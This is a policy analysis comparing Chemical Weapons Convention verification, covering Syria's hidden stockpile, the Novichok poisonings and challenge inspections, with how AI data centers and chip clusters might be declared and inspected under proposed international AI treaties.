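Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a chemical attack that US intelligence said killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It joined partly to avert American air strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and, eventually, 27 production facilities. The OPCW verified the destruction of all of them.

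Syria's declaration of its weapons and production sites was separate from the yearly reports on civilian industry. From 2014 a special OPCW team checked the declaration against samples, documents and interviews. It raised 26 issues, and only seven had been settled by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared.

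By the end of 2024, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times. According to the OPCW, the amendments added a production facility, four research and development facilities, activities involving six chemical warfare agents, and a substantial number of munitions.

Lennie Phillips, a former inspector who led the OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria from 2015 to 2017, told the UN Security Council that Assad's officials had clearly not declared their whole chemical weapons programme, according to the transcript in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). He also said the officials always claimed they had never lost control of the weapons, which makes wartime confusion a poor excuse for these omissions.

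The OPCW had unusually strong rights at Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the state institution where inspectors detected an unexplained Schedule 2 chemical in 2018. In November 2016, the Executive Council ordered twice-yearly inspections of the centre's Barzah and Jamrayah sites, but by November 2024 inspectors had completed only 11 of about 16 rounds. They also found a dual-use chemical in 2022, and two years later Syria had still not explained its origin or purpose. Even with full access to the buildings, inspectors could not make the government account for the suspicious material they found.

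In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, disclose its remaining weapons and settle the open issues. Syria did none of this, and its declaration remained incomplete even after the member states suspended its voting rights in April 2021.

### What came to light after Assad fell

After Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, the new authorities let the OPCW into places it had never been able to visit. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved. Some of these may prove irrelevant, so Assad may have declared more than a fifth of his sites. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and concluded that at least four might have to be declared.

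The largest find came that month, when a team discovered aerial bombs, rockets, chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents at several undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

In June Syria's new government added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to the declaration, its foreign minister said, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria regained its rights in the OPCW on 9 July. In August inspectors watched 42 of the bombs being destroyed, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014.

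The case was still open at the end of November 2026. Dallafior told the Conference that earlier that month a team had identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to SANA's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*. At the same meeting, Syria asked for a timetable for finishing the inspections and destruction, Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports.

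Evidence can disappear even when the host cooperates. In January 2026, an OPCW team went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that had been reported to it, but the cylinders were gone. Syria's National Authority learned that someone had taken them to a scrap yard, where the team found what may have been pieces of them. In March, fighting in the region forced the inspectors to leave Syria, and they did not resume site visits until the spring.

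Libya also declared only part of its stockpile after joining the Convention in 2004. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government reported more mustard agent and several hundred munitions that he had kept back. In both countries the missing weapons came to light after a change of government. In Syria, though, the OPCW had known for years from samples and contradictions in the paperwork that the declaration was wrong. It could not find the missing weapons without access to the places where they were.

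### The poisonings of 2018 and 2020

The OPCW certified in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all of its declared stockpile, almost 40,000 tonnes. On 4 March 2018, someone used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same nerve agent.

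Britain invited the OPCW to take its own samples. Its designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, one of a family that Soviet scientists had developed, but did not determine who had made it. The case against Russia rests on police work and intelligence. British prosecutors have charged three men whom they describe as Russian military intelligence officers, and a public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack.

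In August 2020 Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight from Siberia. A German military laboratory found a nerve agent of the Novichok family in his samples, and French and Swedish laboratories confirmed the finding. At Germany's request the OPCW also collected samples. Its laboratories found a chemical related to some that states had added to Schedule 1 the year before, but this one was not on the list.

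Britain, the United States and others conclude that Russia has kept an undeclared chemical weapons programme. The U.S. government (2018) cited the Salisbury attack in certifying that Russia was violating the Convention. Russia denies having such a programme and denies carrying out the Salisbury and Navalny poisonings. It has suggested that other countries could have made the agent used in Salisbury, and has complained that Germany withheld evidence about Navalny.

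The laboratory results alone cannot settle this, but they narrow the possibilities. The two cases involved related but different chemicals, so a single leftover batch cannot explain both. Whoever was responsible had either kept more than one chemical from old stocks or could still make them. Russia's industrial declarations would not have to include such stocks or production, because an assassin needs a tiny fraction of the amount that makes a factory declarable. Russia's record of filing on time therefore cannot show whether it has a small secret laboratory.

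The OPCW handled a more recent complaint in much the same way. In 2024 Ukraine asked it to examine a grenade and soil from a trench near the front line, and two laboratories independently found CS, a common tear gas. The Convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. The OPCW was satisfied that Ukraine had kept the samples secure, but its account of the results does not assign blame.

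### American doubts about China and Iran

When the US Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it required a yearly report on whether other countries were complying. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) is one of these reports. The U.S. State Department (2025) also publishes a broader report on arms control agreements, which relies on evidence from intelligence agencies and needs the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence.

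In 2018 the U.S. government named Iran, Russia and Syria as countries that it had not certified "in compliance", which means that it was not satisfied. It certified only Russia and Syria as "in non-compliance", accusing them of a breach. It did not name China.

That changed in the early 2020s, when the United States said it could not certify that China had met its obligations, because of concerns about Chinese research on toxins and pharmaceutical-based agents (drugs that could be used as weapons to incapacitate people). This was the weaker of the two findings. The United States did not allege that China had a stockpile, a production plant or a false industrial declaration.

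The United States made the stronger finding against Iran, but on other grounds. It certified Iran as non-compliant for failing to declare a transfer of chemical weapons to Libya in the 1980s, all of its riot control agents and its past production facilities. It also said it suspected that Iran was developing pharmaceutical-based agents for offensive use.

The public evidence for these concerns is mostly about research. For China, it consists largely of work by scientists at military institutes, some of whom had shown interest in military uses. For Iran, the United States cites papers from universities linked to the armed forces, and a 2014 attempt by one of those universities to buy more of a sedative from Chinese exporters than its stated research seemed to require. Defensive or medical programmes can produce similar papers, so this evidence justifies questions but does not prove a breach.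 The classified versions of the reports may contain more evidence, but other governments and the public cannot assess it without seeing it.

Both governments reject the accusations. China calls them groundless and points out that the United States was the last country to finish destroying its declared stockpile. Iran says it opposes all chemical weapons and recalls that Iraq used them against Iranians in the 1980s.

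The law is also less clear here than for nerve agents. The Convention lets states use toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and governments disagreed about whether this covered spraying sedatives on a crowd or on hostage-takers. In December 2021 the member states decided by 85 votes to 10 that it did not, with Russia and China voting against. The decision concerns use, so a military laboratory can still study these drugs for protective or medical purposes. A laboratory that works with small amounts of unlisted chemicals does not have to appear in any industrial declaration.

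### The inspection nobody requests

The Convention provides for challenge inspections to address suspicions of this kind, and these can take inspectors even to a military base or a secret laboratory. The accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, 31 out of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

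The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its point of entry. It then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so it can have five days to prepare, the same notice an ordinary OCPF gets. Meanwhile, it must record the vehicles leaving the site, and the inspectors can watch the exits once they arrive. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours, although the host may use managed access to protect military secrets.

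No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997, though the OPCW trains its inspectors for one.

A false accusation can do lasting diplomatic damage to the government that makes it. In 1993 the United States claimed that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, a search in a Saudi port found none, and China has cited the incident ever since as an example of American bullying.

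An accuser can also be right even if the inspection finds no proof. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site houses a secret programme, and that inspectors would find proof half the time if it does. The inspection then has a 40% chance of finding proof. If it finds nothing, there is still a two-thirds chance that the programme exists, but the accused state could cite the clean result for years. Five days' warning makes inspectors more likely to miss a programme, especially in a small laboratory, which is easier to empty than a factory.

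Requesting an inspection could also expose a spy or an intercepted message. The accuser must name the site and give the information behind its concern, which may help the accused government work out how the accuser found out. Continuing to watch the site may therefore seem more useful to the accuser than a single visit.

An accused state could also retaliate by asking for an inspection of one of the accuser's military laboratories. This would be especially awkward for the United States, because the president has the legal power to refuse inspections, but using it would break the treaty that Washington was trying to enforce.

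Politics in the Executive Council would probably matter more after the inspection than before it. Blocking a request takes 31 votes, which few accused states could gather. But a Council decision on the findings needs two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so an accused state can block one if only 14 members vote against it or abstain. In April 2018, six members voted for Russia's proposal for a joint investigation of the Salisbury attack, 15 voted against and 17 abstained. The 2020 demand that Syria complete its declaration passed with 29 votes, one more than it needed, even though the OPCW had been documenting gaps in it for six years.

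The same divisions remain. In March 2026 Russia told the Security Council that the OPCW was searching for supposedly concealed Syrian weapons on behalf of the West. After inspectors found such weapons in May, Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. China welcomed Syria's cooperation but complained that some OPCW accountability mechanisms had exceeded their mandates, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026).

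Governments therefore use gentler methods. They impose sanctions, send formal questions through the Executive Council or, like Britain, Germany and Ukraine, invite the OPCW to take or analyse samples from their own territory. An invitation carries little risk of embarrassment, but it doesn't give inspectors access to the laboratory that made the agent.

After almost 30 years without a request, the threat of a challenge inspection is probably weak. It may still deter some governments, because a state planning a secret site cannot be sure that no one will ever request one.

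### Can state laboratories be separated from state factories?

None of these cases shows that a commercial company such as Sinopec filed a false industrial declaration, or that the errors inspectors find in civilian declarations conceal anything worse. Syria hid munitions, storage sites and research facilities, and the allegations against Russia, China and Iran mostly concern state institutes, military laboratories and universities.

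These cases may suggest that industry inspections have some effect. A government that wants to make a nerve agent has good reason to avoid a plant that foreign inspectors could visit at short notice. If inspections push such work out of declared factories into smaller hidden sites, weapons become harder to produce in bulk, although the sites are harder to find.

The separation is less convincing when one government owns both the factory and the laboratory. Suppose a state-owned factory makes 12,000 tonnes of unlisted chemicals a year, and a ministry tells it to send 200 kilograms of an ordinary ingredient to a military institute. The factory's declaration is still correct, because an OCPF reports a range for its production and doesn't have to name its customers. A private company might ask why the institute wanted the chemical, or require an export licence if the buyer were foreign. The manager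 of a state-owned factory can ask too, but answers to the government that gave the order.

In October 2020 the European Union imposed sanctions on Russia's State Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology in Moscow over Navalny's poisoning. The Ministry of Industry and Trade oversees the institute and is also Russia's National Authority. If the accusation is right, the ministry that declares the country's chemical plants to the OPCW also oversees an institute that worked on the undeclared programme.

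Inspectors can examine some Chinese military research at the declared Schedule 1 facilities of the Institute of Chemical Defence. But they don't visit every laboratory at the institute, and the American concerns also cover research elsewhere.

Private ownership doesn't guarantee that a company will stay out of a chemical weapons program either. In the 1980s, private firms in West Germany and other Western countries sold Iraq equipment and ingredients that it used to make chemical weapons. Some may not have known the purpose, and others probably preferred not to ask. The important safeguard is having someone outside the government's control, such as a customs officer in another country or a foreign shareholder, who can notice an odd order and report it.

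Syria may soon provide better evidence on whether commercial plants can be treated separately from military programmes. Its new government has given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents, which may identify the suppliers of a weapons programme that acquired about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. If purchase orders show that Syria's state-owned civilian factories provided chemicals, equipment or staff, the case for treating the two separately will be much weaker. It will be stronger if the programme relied on its own workshops and foreign traders.

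## What would a declaration of AI data centers have to contain in a state-led economy?

A useful declaration, submitted several times a year, would give the location, owner and main users of every large group of AI chips. China could probably compile a first list of its large AI data centers more easily than its list of chemical plants, because the data centers are fewer and draw enough electricity to stand out. Keeping the list accurate would be harder, because operators can move chips, rent them to a customer abroad or switch them to a different task within hours.

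### What current proposals ask for

No treaty requires states to declare AI data centers, but several research groups have worked out what a declaration might contain. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers such AI a threat to human survival, and they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for their plan.

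The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Any connected set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would send a register of these chips to a Coalition Technical Body, the draft's counterpart to the Secretariat. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, the connections between them, and serial numbers where available.

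*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much higher threshold. This working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, had not yet been formally peer reviewed. It proposes checking projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and suggests that the threshold could rise to hundreds of thousands of chips. Companies would declare the large clusters they own and what they use such clusters for, including their models, training data and code. Because these are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, secure hardware would test them without showing them to the other side.

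*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One is that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, so rules would have to cover small data centers too. Another is that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may also need to cover.

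| Element | Chemical industry | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Plant site | Connected set of chips in a declared facility | Chips under one controller, even at several sites |
| Threshold | 1 kg to 200 tonnes, depending on the chemical | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Thousands of high-end chips |
| Who reports | The state, using companies' figures | The state | Organisations that own or use the chips |
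| Deadline | Yearly | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days | At intervals the parties choose |
| Main outside checks | Trading partners' figures | Sales records, satellite images, power use | Tracing chips from factory to destruction, reports from staff, intelligence |

Scher and colleagues often cite the Convention, for example as a precedent for challenge inspections, transfer bans, dispute settlement and withdrawal. But their example for declaring chips is the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that states declared in order to destroy or convert them. Civilian chemical plants, which stay open and appear in a new declaration every year, are a closer match to commercial data centers. Baker and colleagues adapt a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and Harack and colleagues draw comparisons with civilian nuclear energy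 and a Cold War missile treaty.

### Building, campus, operator or chip?

Declarations under the chemical weapons system list industry by plant site, which gives inspectors an address and keeps the list to a manageable length. This works less well within a site, where states often miscount plants that share pipework.

A data center campus has a fence too, and a satellite can photograph it. But chips in different buildings, or even different provinces, can work on the same task. If a company spreads 8,000 chips over ten cities, a list of campuses shows ten modest sites and no large project. Counting chips by operator would reveal the project, and Baker and colleagues treat all the chips one organisation controls as a single cluster. However, nobody can see from outside who controls a building.

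A registry of individual chips would track the hardware when it moves. Baker and colleagues think a registry would help but is not strictly necessary. The case for one is stronger in a state-led economy, because outsiders could use serial numbers to compare the government's list with a foreign manufacturer's.

It is probably most practical to declare each campus with a list of its chips and the companies that own and use them. An analyst could then add up one company's chips across all its sites. As in the chemical system, the state should also declare national totals, including chips in warehouses and repair shops. Scher and colleagues would count even a broken chip as working until officials certify its destruction, which would stop a government from writing off chips that still run.

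The proposed definition treats chips as a connected set if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they share a workload. Two standard servers with eight H100s each have exactly 16 chips and stay exempt, while a third server in the same building would bring all 24 chips into the register. This definition is easier to apply than the rule for shared pipework. Two sites joined by a fast cable would be harder to classify than servers in one building, because the owner can change the speed of the link.

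### How low should the threshold be?

Low thresholds gave the chemical system a very long list of declared sites, most of them "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs) that wait decades for an inspection. A threshold of 16 chips would probably make the AI list very long too, because it would cover universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies as well as the big developers.

Scher and colleagues need a low threshold because their draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which was slightly less than developers used for near-frontier models in 2025. The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach that limit, under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about efficiency. The electricity figures cover the chips alone, at 700 watts per H100.

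| H100-equivalents | Electricity | Time to reach the banned level | When the draft's timetable expects registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Day 1 |

If the threshold were several thousand chips, a cluster of 1,000 would stay off the list even though it could be used to break this ban in under two weeks. A threshold that high makes sense only for rules about much larger projects, the kind Baker and colleagues have in mind. States would therefore have to agree on what they want to restrict before choosing a threshold.

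States would also have to consider which undeclared data centers they could find. Scher and colleagues expect data centers with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 to be relatively easy. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000 chips, and think clusters below 100 may become quite difficult to find. A state could honestly declare its smallest clusters, but other states would have little way to notice if it left some out.

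The rules for Schedule 2 chemicals offer a way to handle this, because they set the inspection threshold at ten times the declaration threshold. States could, for example, declare clusters above 100 chips but open only those above 1,000 to routine inspection. The full list of declared clusters would still be useful for checking sales records.

Any threshold gives operators a reason to stay just below it. An operator could split 3,000 chips into 200 sets of 15, each exempt. The draft forbids this, but a set of 15 chips that belongs to a hidden network looks much like one that belongs to a small firm. Britain collects reports from chemical companies below the Convention's thresholds. Doing the same for chips would help, because officials could see that one buyer was behind many small purchases. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every sale, and ask states only for "reasonable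 efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters.

The Convention's lists rarely change, but a chip threshold would soon go out of date, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. The draft allows the head of the technical body to change the threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The coalition's Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, would have to approve the change within 30 days, or it would lapse.

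### Which office reports, and how often?

In China, the obvious candidate to compile the declaration is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which already runs the chemical declarations office. It also regulates telecoms companies and licenses commercial data centers, so it could start from a list of licence holders. But its job includes promoting the industry it would be reporting on, as it does with chemicals, and a civilian ministry may struggle to get chip counts from the armed forces. India placed its chemical authority in the Cabinet Secretariat, above individual ministries, which would suit chips that belong to several branches of the state better.

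Whichever office makes the declaration will first need legal powers. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 American law implementing the Convention as a precedent for binding private companies. But the United States took about three years to submit its first industry declaration, and the draft agreement gives states only 120 days after it enters into force. China could probably meet that deadline for state-owned operators by ordering them to report, while the United States would need to have its law and regulations in place beforehand.

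The draft's timetable does not fully fit the deadline either. States would have to register every cluster above 16 chips within 120 days, but officials would still be looking for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips in the second year. In the meantime, other governments could not tell whether officials had not yet found a missing cluster or had left it out on purpose.

Yearly reports would be much too slow for chips. Under the chemical timetable, hardware that a company installed in January 2025 might not appear in a declaration until the end of March 2026. Even with filings every 90 days, a cluster of 1,000 chips could complete seven training runs at the draft's banned level between filings. The draft reduces this delay by requiring 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval before anyone moves AI chips, at home or abroad.

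More frequent filing also means more late filings. About a quarter of states miss the yearly deadline for chemical declarations. If 80 states had to report on chips four times a year and a quarter were late each time, the technical body would have to follow up on 80 late filings a year. China has filed its chemical declarations on time, which suggests that it would manage the more frequent chip filings.

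A periodic declaration can reliably cover where the chips are, who owns them and who has a long lease, but no filing schedule can keep up with what the chips are doing. A chemical plant usually has to clean or refit its equipment before it makes something new, whereas a data center can switch from answering customers' questions to training a model the same afternoon. Verifying current workloads would require checks on the chips themselves.

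Remote rental also makes it harder to tell who is using the chips. If a Chinese laboratory rents 5,000 chips in Malaysia, the chips belong on Malaysia's register, and no goods cross China's border for either country to record. The chemical system doesn't have this problem, because a company cannot use a reactor without sending materials and people to it. If the declaration named every large tenant, including foreign ones, other governments could connect the chips with the laboratory.

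### Can exporters' and importers' chip records be matched?

Export and import records should be much easier to match for chips than for chemicals, where most of the larger transfers show a discrepancy. Suppose an exporter ships 1,000 servers with eight AI chips each on 20 December, and they arrive on 8 January. The exporting country's customs office records 8,000 chips for the old year, and the importing country's records 1,000 servers for the new one. The yearly totals would not match, as happens with chemicals, but serial numbers would show at once that both records describe the same chips.

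The draft's rule resembles the one for Schedule 1 chemicals, which are reported shipment by shipment. Almost all of those records agree. There would be far more international chip shipments, so some mistakes would remain, but computers can compare serial numbers in bulk.

Sales records could also be used to estimate how many AI chips a country has, because only a few companies supply them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for the specialized memory they need. Nobody can make a similar estimate for the unlisted chemicals that OCPFs produce.

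Suppose these records show that a country has received chips worth 1 million H100-equivalents. Its register lists 900,000, small owners hold 20,000, and certificates show that 30,000 have been destroyed. The remaining 50,000 are missing, so the government has accounted for 95% of the total. That would be an excellent result for a list of chemical plants, but the missing chips, if gathered in one place, could be used to reach the draft's banned training level in less than six hours. Chip records therefore have to be much more complete than chemical declarations to give the same reassurance.

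Smuggling makes a complete declaration harder to get. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. If a distributor in a third country buys chips legally and secretly sends them on, the exporter's and the distributor's records still match, although the chips are somewhere else. The company in China that ends up with the chips has reason not to declare them, because doing so would reveal how it got them. An amnesty for chips already smuggled in would probably make the first register more complete, though the US government might see it as a reward for smuggling.

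Matching records between countries cannot track chips that a country makes for itself. China has a growing chip industry, and a processor that a Chinese factory sells to a Chinese data center never appears in another country's records. The draft proposes monitoring chips from the moment a factory makes them, and halting production at any factory where this is not possible. Without such monitoring, the check would weaken each year as Chinese chips replaced imported ones.

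Large data centers leave other traces that most chemical plants do not. A data center with more than 10,000 chips needs an electrical substation and gives off a lot of heat, and satellites can detect both. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which draw similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted one into a data center. These methods become unreliable at around 1,000 chips, which could fit in a warehouse or a university basement.

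### One campus with three users

Suppose a telecoms company owned by China's central government has a fenced campus in Guizhou, a province with many data centers. The four buildings on the campus hold chips equivalent to 20,000 H100s.

| Building | H100-equivalents | Owner of the chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12,000 | Private AI laboratory | The laboratory, on a long lease |
| C | 5,000 | Telecoms company | Cloud customers, who rent by the hour |
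| D | 3,000 | Telecoms company | Defense institute |

Under rules like those for an OCPF, China would declare one site and could name only the telecoms company as its operator. The declaration would be correct, but other governments would not learn that the laboratory and the institute were there. The draft treaty's register would list all 20,000 chips and their serial numbers, but it would not have to name the users. Baker and colleagues' approach would reveal the most, because the telecoms company and the laboratory would each declare the chips they own, and the laboratory and the institute would also have to declare how they use the chips.

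Two companies reporting on one campus can easily get the total wrong. If the telecoms company declares the whole campus and the laboratory also declares buildings A and B, the total comes to 32,000. If each expects the other to report those buildings, the total comes to 8,000. Serial numbers would expose the double count but not the omission. The telecoms company controls the gate and the power supply, so it should declare the whole campus, and each large tenant should confirm its own part.

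Deciding what counts as military is harder. The Convention has no general exemption for chemical plants that belong to the armed forces, and China declares two Schedule 1 facilities at its Institute of Chemical Defence. Scher and colleagues also include military chips in the register, but would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, which would give governments a reason to call a site sensitive.

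If China could classify the whole campus as military because of the 3,000 chips in building D, the other 17,000 would be exempt from normal inspection. If classification depended on ownership, building D would count as civilian, because a telecoms company owns it. Classifying each building by its user works better, but it fails in building C if the institute rents 500 chips there for a weekend.

The best compromise is probably to declare the location and number of chips in building D without describing the work. Other states would then know that 3,000 chips were in military use, and could object if the number grew to 15,000. Harack and colleagues consider it good practice to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A separate building with its own electricity meter and network would partly achieve this. The United States and other countries with military AI projects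 would want similar protection, so both the US and Chinese governments would probably reject a rule that seemed too intrusive for building D.

Most of the usual errors in chemical filings would have a counterpart on this campus.

| Frequent error in chemical filings | How it could recur |
|---|---|
| Wrong main activity | The company reports "cloud services", although 60% of the chips belong to a laboratory that trains models |
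| Wrong number of plants | Officials disagree about whether buildings A and B are one cluster or two |
| Wrong product code | A clerk enters the wrong chip model, so the conversion to H100-equivalents is wrong |
| Unclear production capacity | Less likely, because the conversion uses the chip's published specifications |
| Shipments at the turn of the year | 2,000 new chips appear in both the supplier's stock and the campus's, or in neither |

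These mistakes would be a nuisance, but serial numbers and a phone call could resolve most of them. Leaving out building D would be far more serious, and someone would have to do it on purpose.

### Does state ownership make the list more reliable?

There is a good case that state control makes a declaration easier to compile. Beijing owns the three main telecoms operators and the companies that run the electricity grid, and it licenses private data centers. A single order could make all of them report their chip counts in the same format by the same date. Officials could then check the reports against electricity bills to look for large customers that had not reported. The US government would have to obtain the same information from many private companies and utilities, some of which would probably go to court.

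State control can also make a site easier to hide. The government can leave it out of the telecoms company's accounts, the grid company's customer list, the land register and the customs records, and these will all still agree. In a market economy, a landlord, a lender or a local newspaper may have a record that the government does not control. Scher and colleagues recognise that a country could deliberately undermine its own search for chips, and stress that China and the United States would each need assurance about the other. Private ownership doesn't remove the danger, since an American company working on a secret government contract might also keep quiet about a site.

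The chemical record does not settle which effect is larger. It suggests that legal powers matter more than ownership for finding plants that officials have overlooked, and that governments with something to hide keep it out of the declared industry altogether. State control helps most against careless omissions, which should be rare among large AI data centers because officials are unlikely to overlook a campus that uses as much power as a town. If a large site is missing from the register, the government has probably left it out deliberately, so the pessimistic view matters more for data centers than for chemical plants.

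A government has less control over evidence about data centers, however, than over evidence about chemicals. It cannot edit another country's satellite images or TSMC's sales records. To hide a site, it would also need everyone who built, supplied and ran it to stay silent. Baker and colleagues include construction workers, equipment suppliers and accountants among those who could report an undeclared cluster. For a site with 10,000 imported chips, this outside evidence is probably strong enough that state ownership makes little difference. For 1,000 Chinese-made chips in an ordinary building, other governments would have little evidence except the Chinese declaration and what their own intelligence agencies could find.

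## What would inspectors need at an AI data center, and would states admit them?

Inspectors could count the chips in a large data center within a day or two and trace the cables between them. It would be much harder to find out what the chips had been doing before the inspection. Inspectors would need logs that the host can't alter, and the equipment for producing such logs was still unproven in 2026. Neither China nor the United States appears to have said publicly whether it would admit foreign inspectors to its data centers.

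### Chips, cables and past work

| What inspectors must establish | Chemical counterpart | Evidence at the site |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are, and of which type | Reactors and other equipment | Serial numbers, compared with the register |
| How the chips connect | Pipework between reactors | Cables, switches and network settings |
| What work the chips did | Production records and samples | Activity logs, if the host cannot alter them |

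*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds that inspectors could check the chips for signs of tampering and confirm that the site's total computing power stays within any agreed limit.

Counting is the easiest of these tasks. Suppose the imaginary campus in Guizhou holds its 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers, and 25 of the servers do not match the register. Inspectors who check 300 servers at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 25. At five minutes per server, three pairs of inspectors could finish in a working day. They would read the serial numbers off the hardware themselves, whereas chemical inspectors rely heavily on company paperwork. But a random check covers only the servers the host shows inspectors. To look for a hidden room, they would also need a floor plan and the site's electricity figures.

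Inspectors can also trace the cables, but the operator can change many network settings from a keyboard. Tracing the cables would show inspectors how many chips could work together on one task, but not how many did.

For the third task, inspectors have no good physical equivalent of chemical sampling. Chemical production can leave residues that inspectors can detect in samples long afterwards, but a chip used last month to train a model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

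The notice period therefore matters differently than at a chemical plant. With the five days' notice that an OCPF gets, the Guizhou campus could hardly remove 2,500 servers unnoticed, since they would weigh around 300 tonnes. But an operator can stop a training run in minutes, and even inspectors who arrived without warning would see only the work under way at that moment.

### Accounting for chip-hours

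Chemical inspectors look for missing production by adding up tonnes, and data center inspectors could try something similar with chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose its operator declares jobs that used 5.9 million and reports 700,000 hours of idle time. That leaves 600,000 chip-hours unexplained. Under the efficiency assumptions of Scher and colleagues, a training run at the level their draft treaty bans takes about 280,000 chip-hours, so the gap would be large enough for two. To rule out even one such run, inspectors would have to account for the site's computing to within about 4%.

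An electricity meter would give inspectors an independent total of the electricity used, but Wasil and colleagues warn that energy use gives only a rough estimate of computing and may reveal only large violations. A meter also can't show whether the operator used the electricity for a permitted job or a banned one. Wasil and colleagues conclude that inspectors will probably be able to detect unauthorised training only if the chips keep activity logs.

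### Equipment that could keep a trustworthy record

One option is to build the log into the chip. The chip would record traces of each job and sign them with a secret key, so that any later change would show. According to Baker and colleagues, this would give the clearest view of what a chip has done, and some of the necessary security features are already common. But China and the United States would each worry about hidden functions in chips designed in the other country. Owners might also have to replace older chips that lack the features.

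An early commercial attempt shows that such controls can be fragile. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards with built-in software that detected cryptocurrency mining and slowed it down. Nvidia accidentally removed the limit on one model by releasing the wrong driver, and by the following year miners had software that bypassed it on others. A government trying to bypass such controls would have far greater resources than the miners did.

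A simpler check would send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing. Inspectors could then visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the hardware matched the usage reports.

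A second option is to put monitoring devices on the network. Chips that train a large model together must exchange data constantly. A device on the cables could intercept this traffic and check whether it matches the job the operator declared. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add such devices to existing data centers, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

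The third approach combines power meters with repeat calculations. The operator records and declares each job. A separate computer that both sides trust then repeats randomly chosen pieces of the work to check whether the results match, while the meters help show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing. Suppose an operator divides a month of training into 720 one-hour pieces and falsifies 5% of them. Repeating 20 pieces would have a 64% chance of exposing the fraud, and repeating 60 would have a 95% chance. But if the original run used 10,000 chips, a trusted computer with 1,000 similar chips would need 25 days to repeat those 60 hours. States would have to build a large trusted facility or find a way to check shorter pieces.

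The trusted computer could protect trade secrets by releasing only the result of the check, without the code or data. Harack and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data center" for this purpose. Both sides would examine its hardware and software before using it.

| Method | Can it work with existing chips? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
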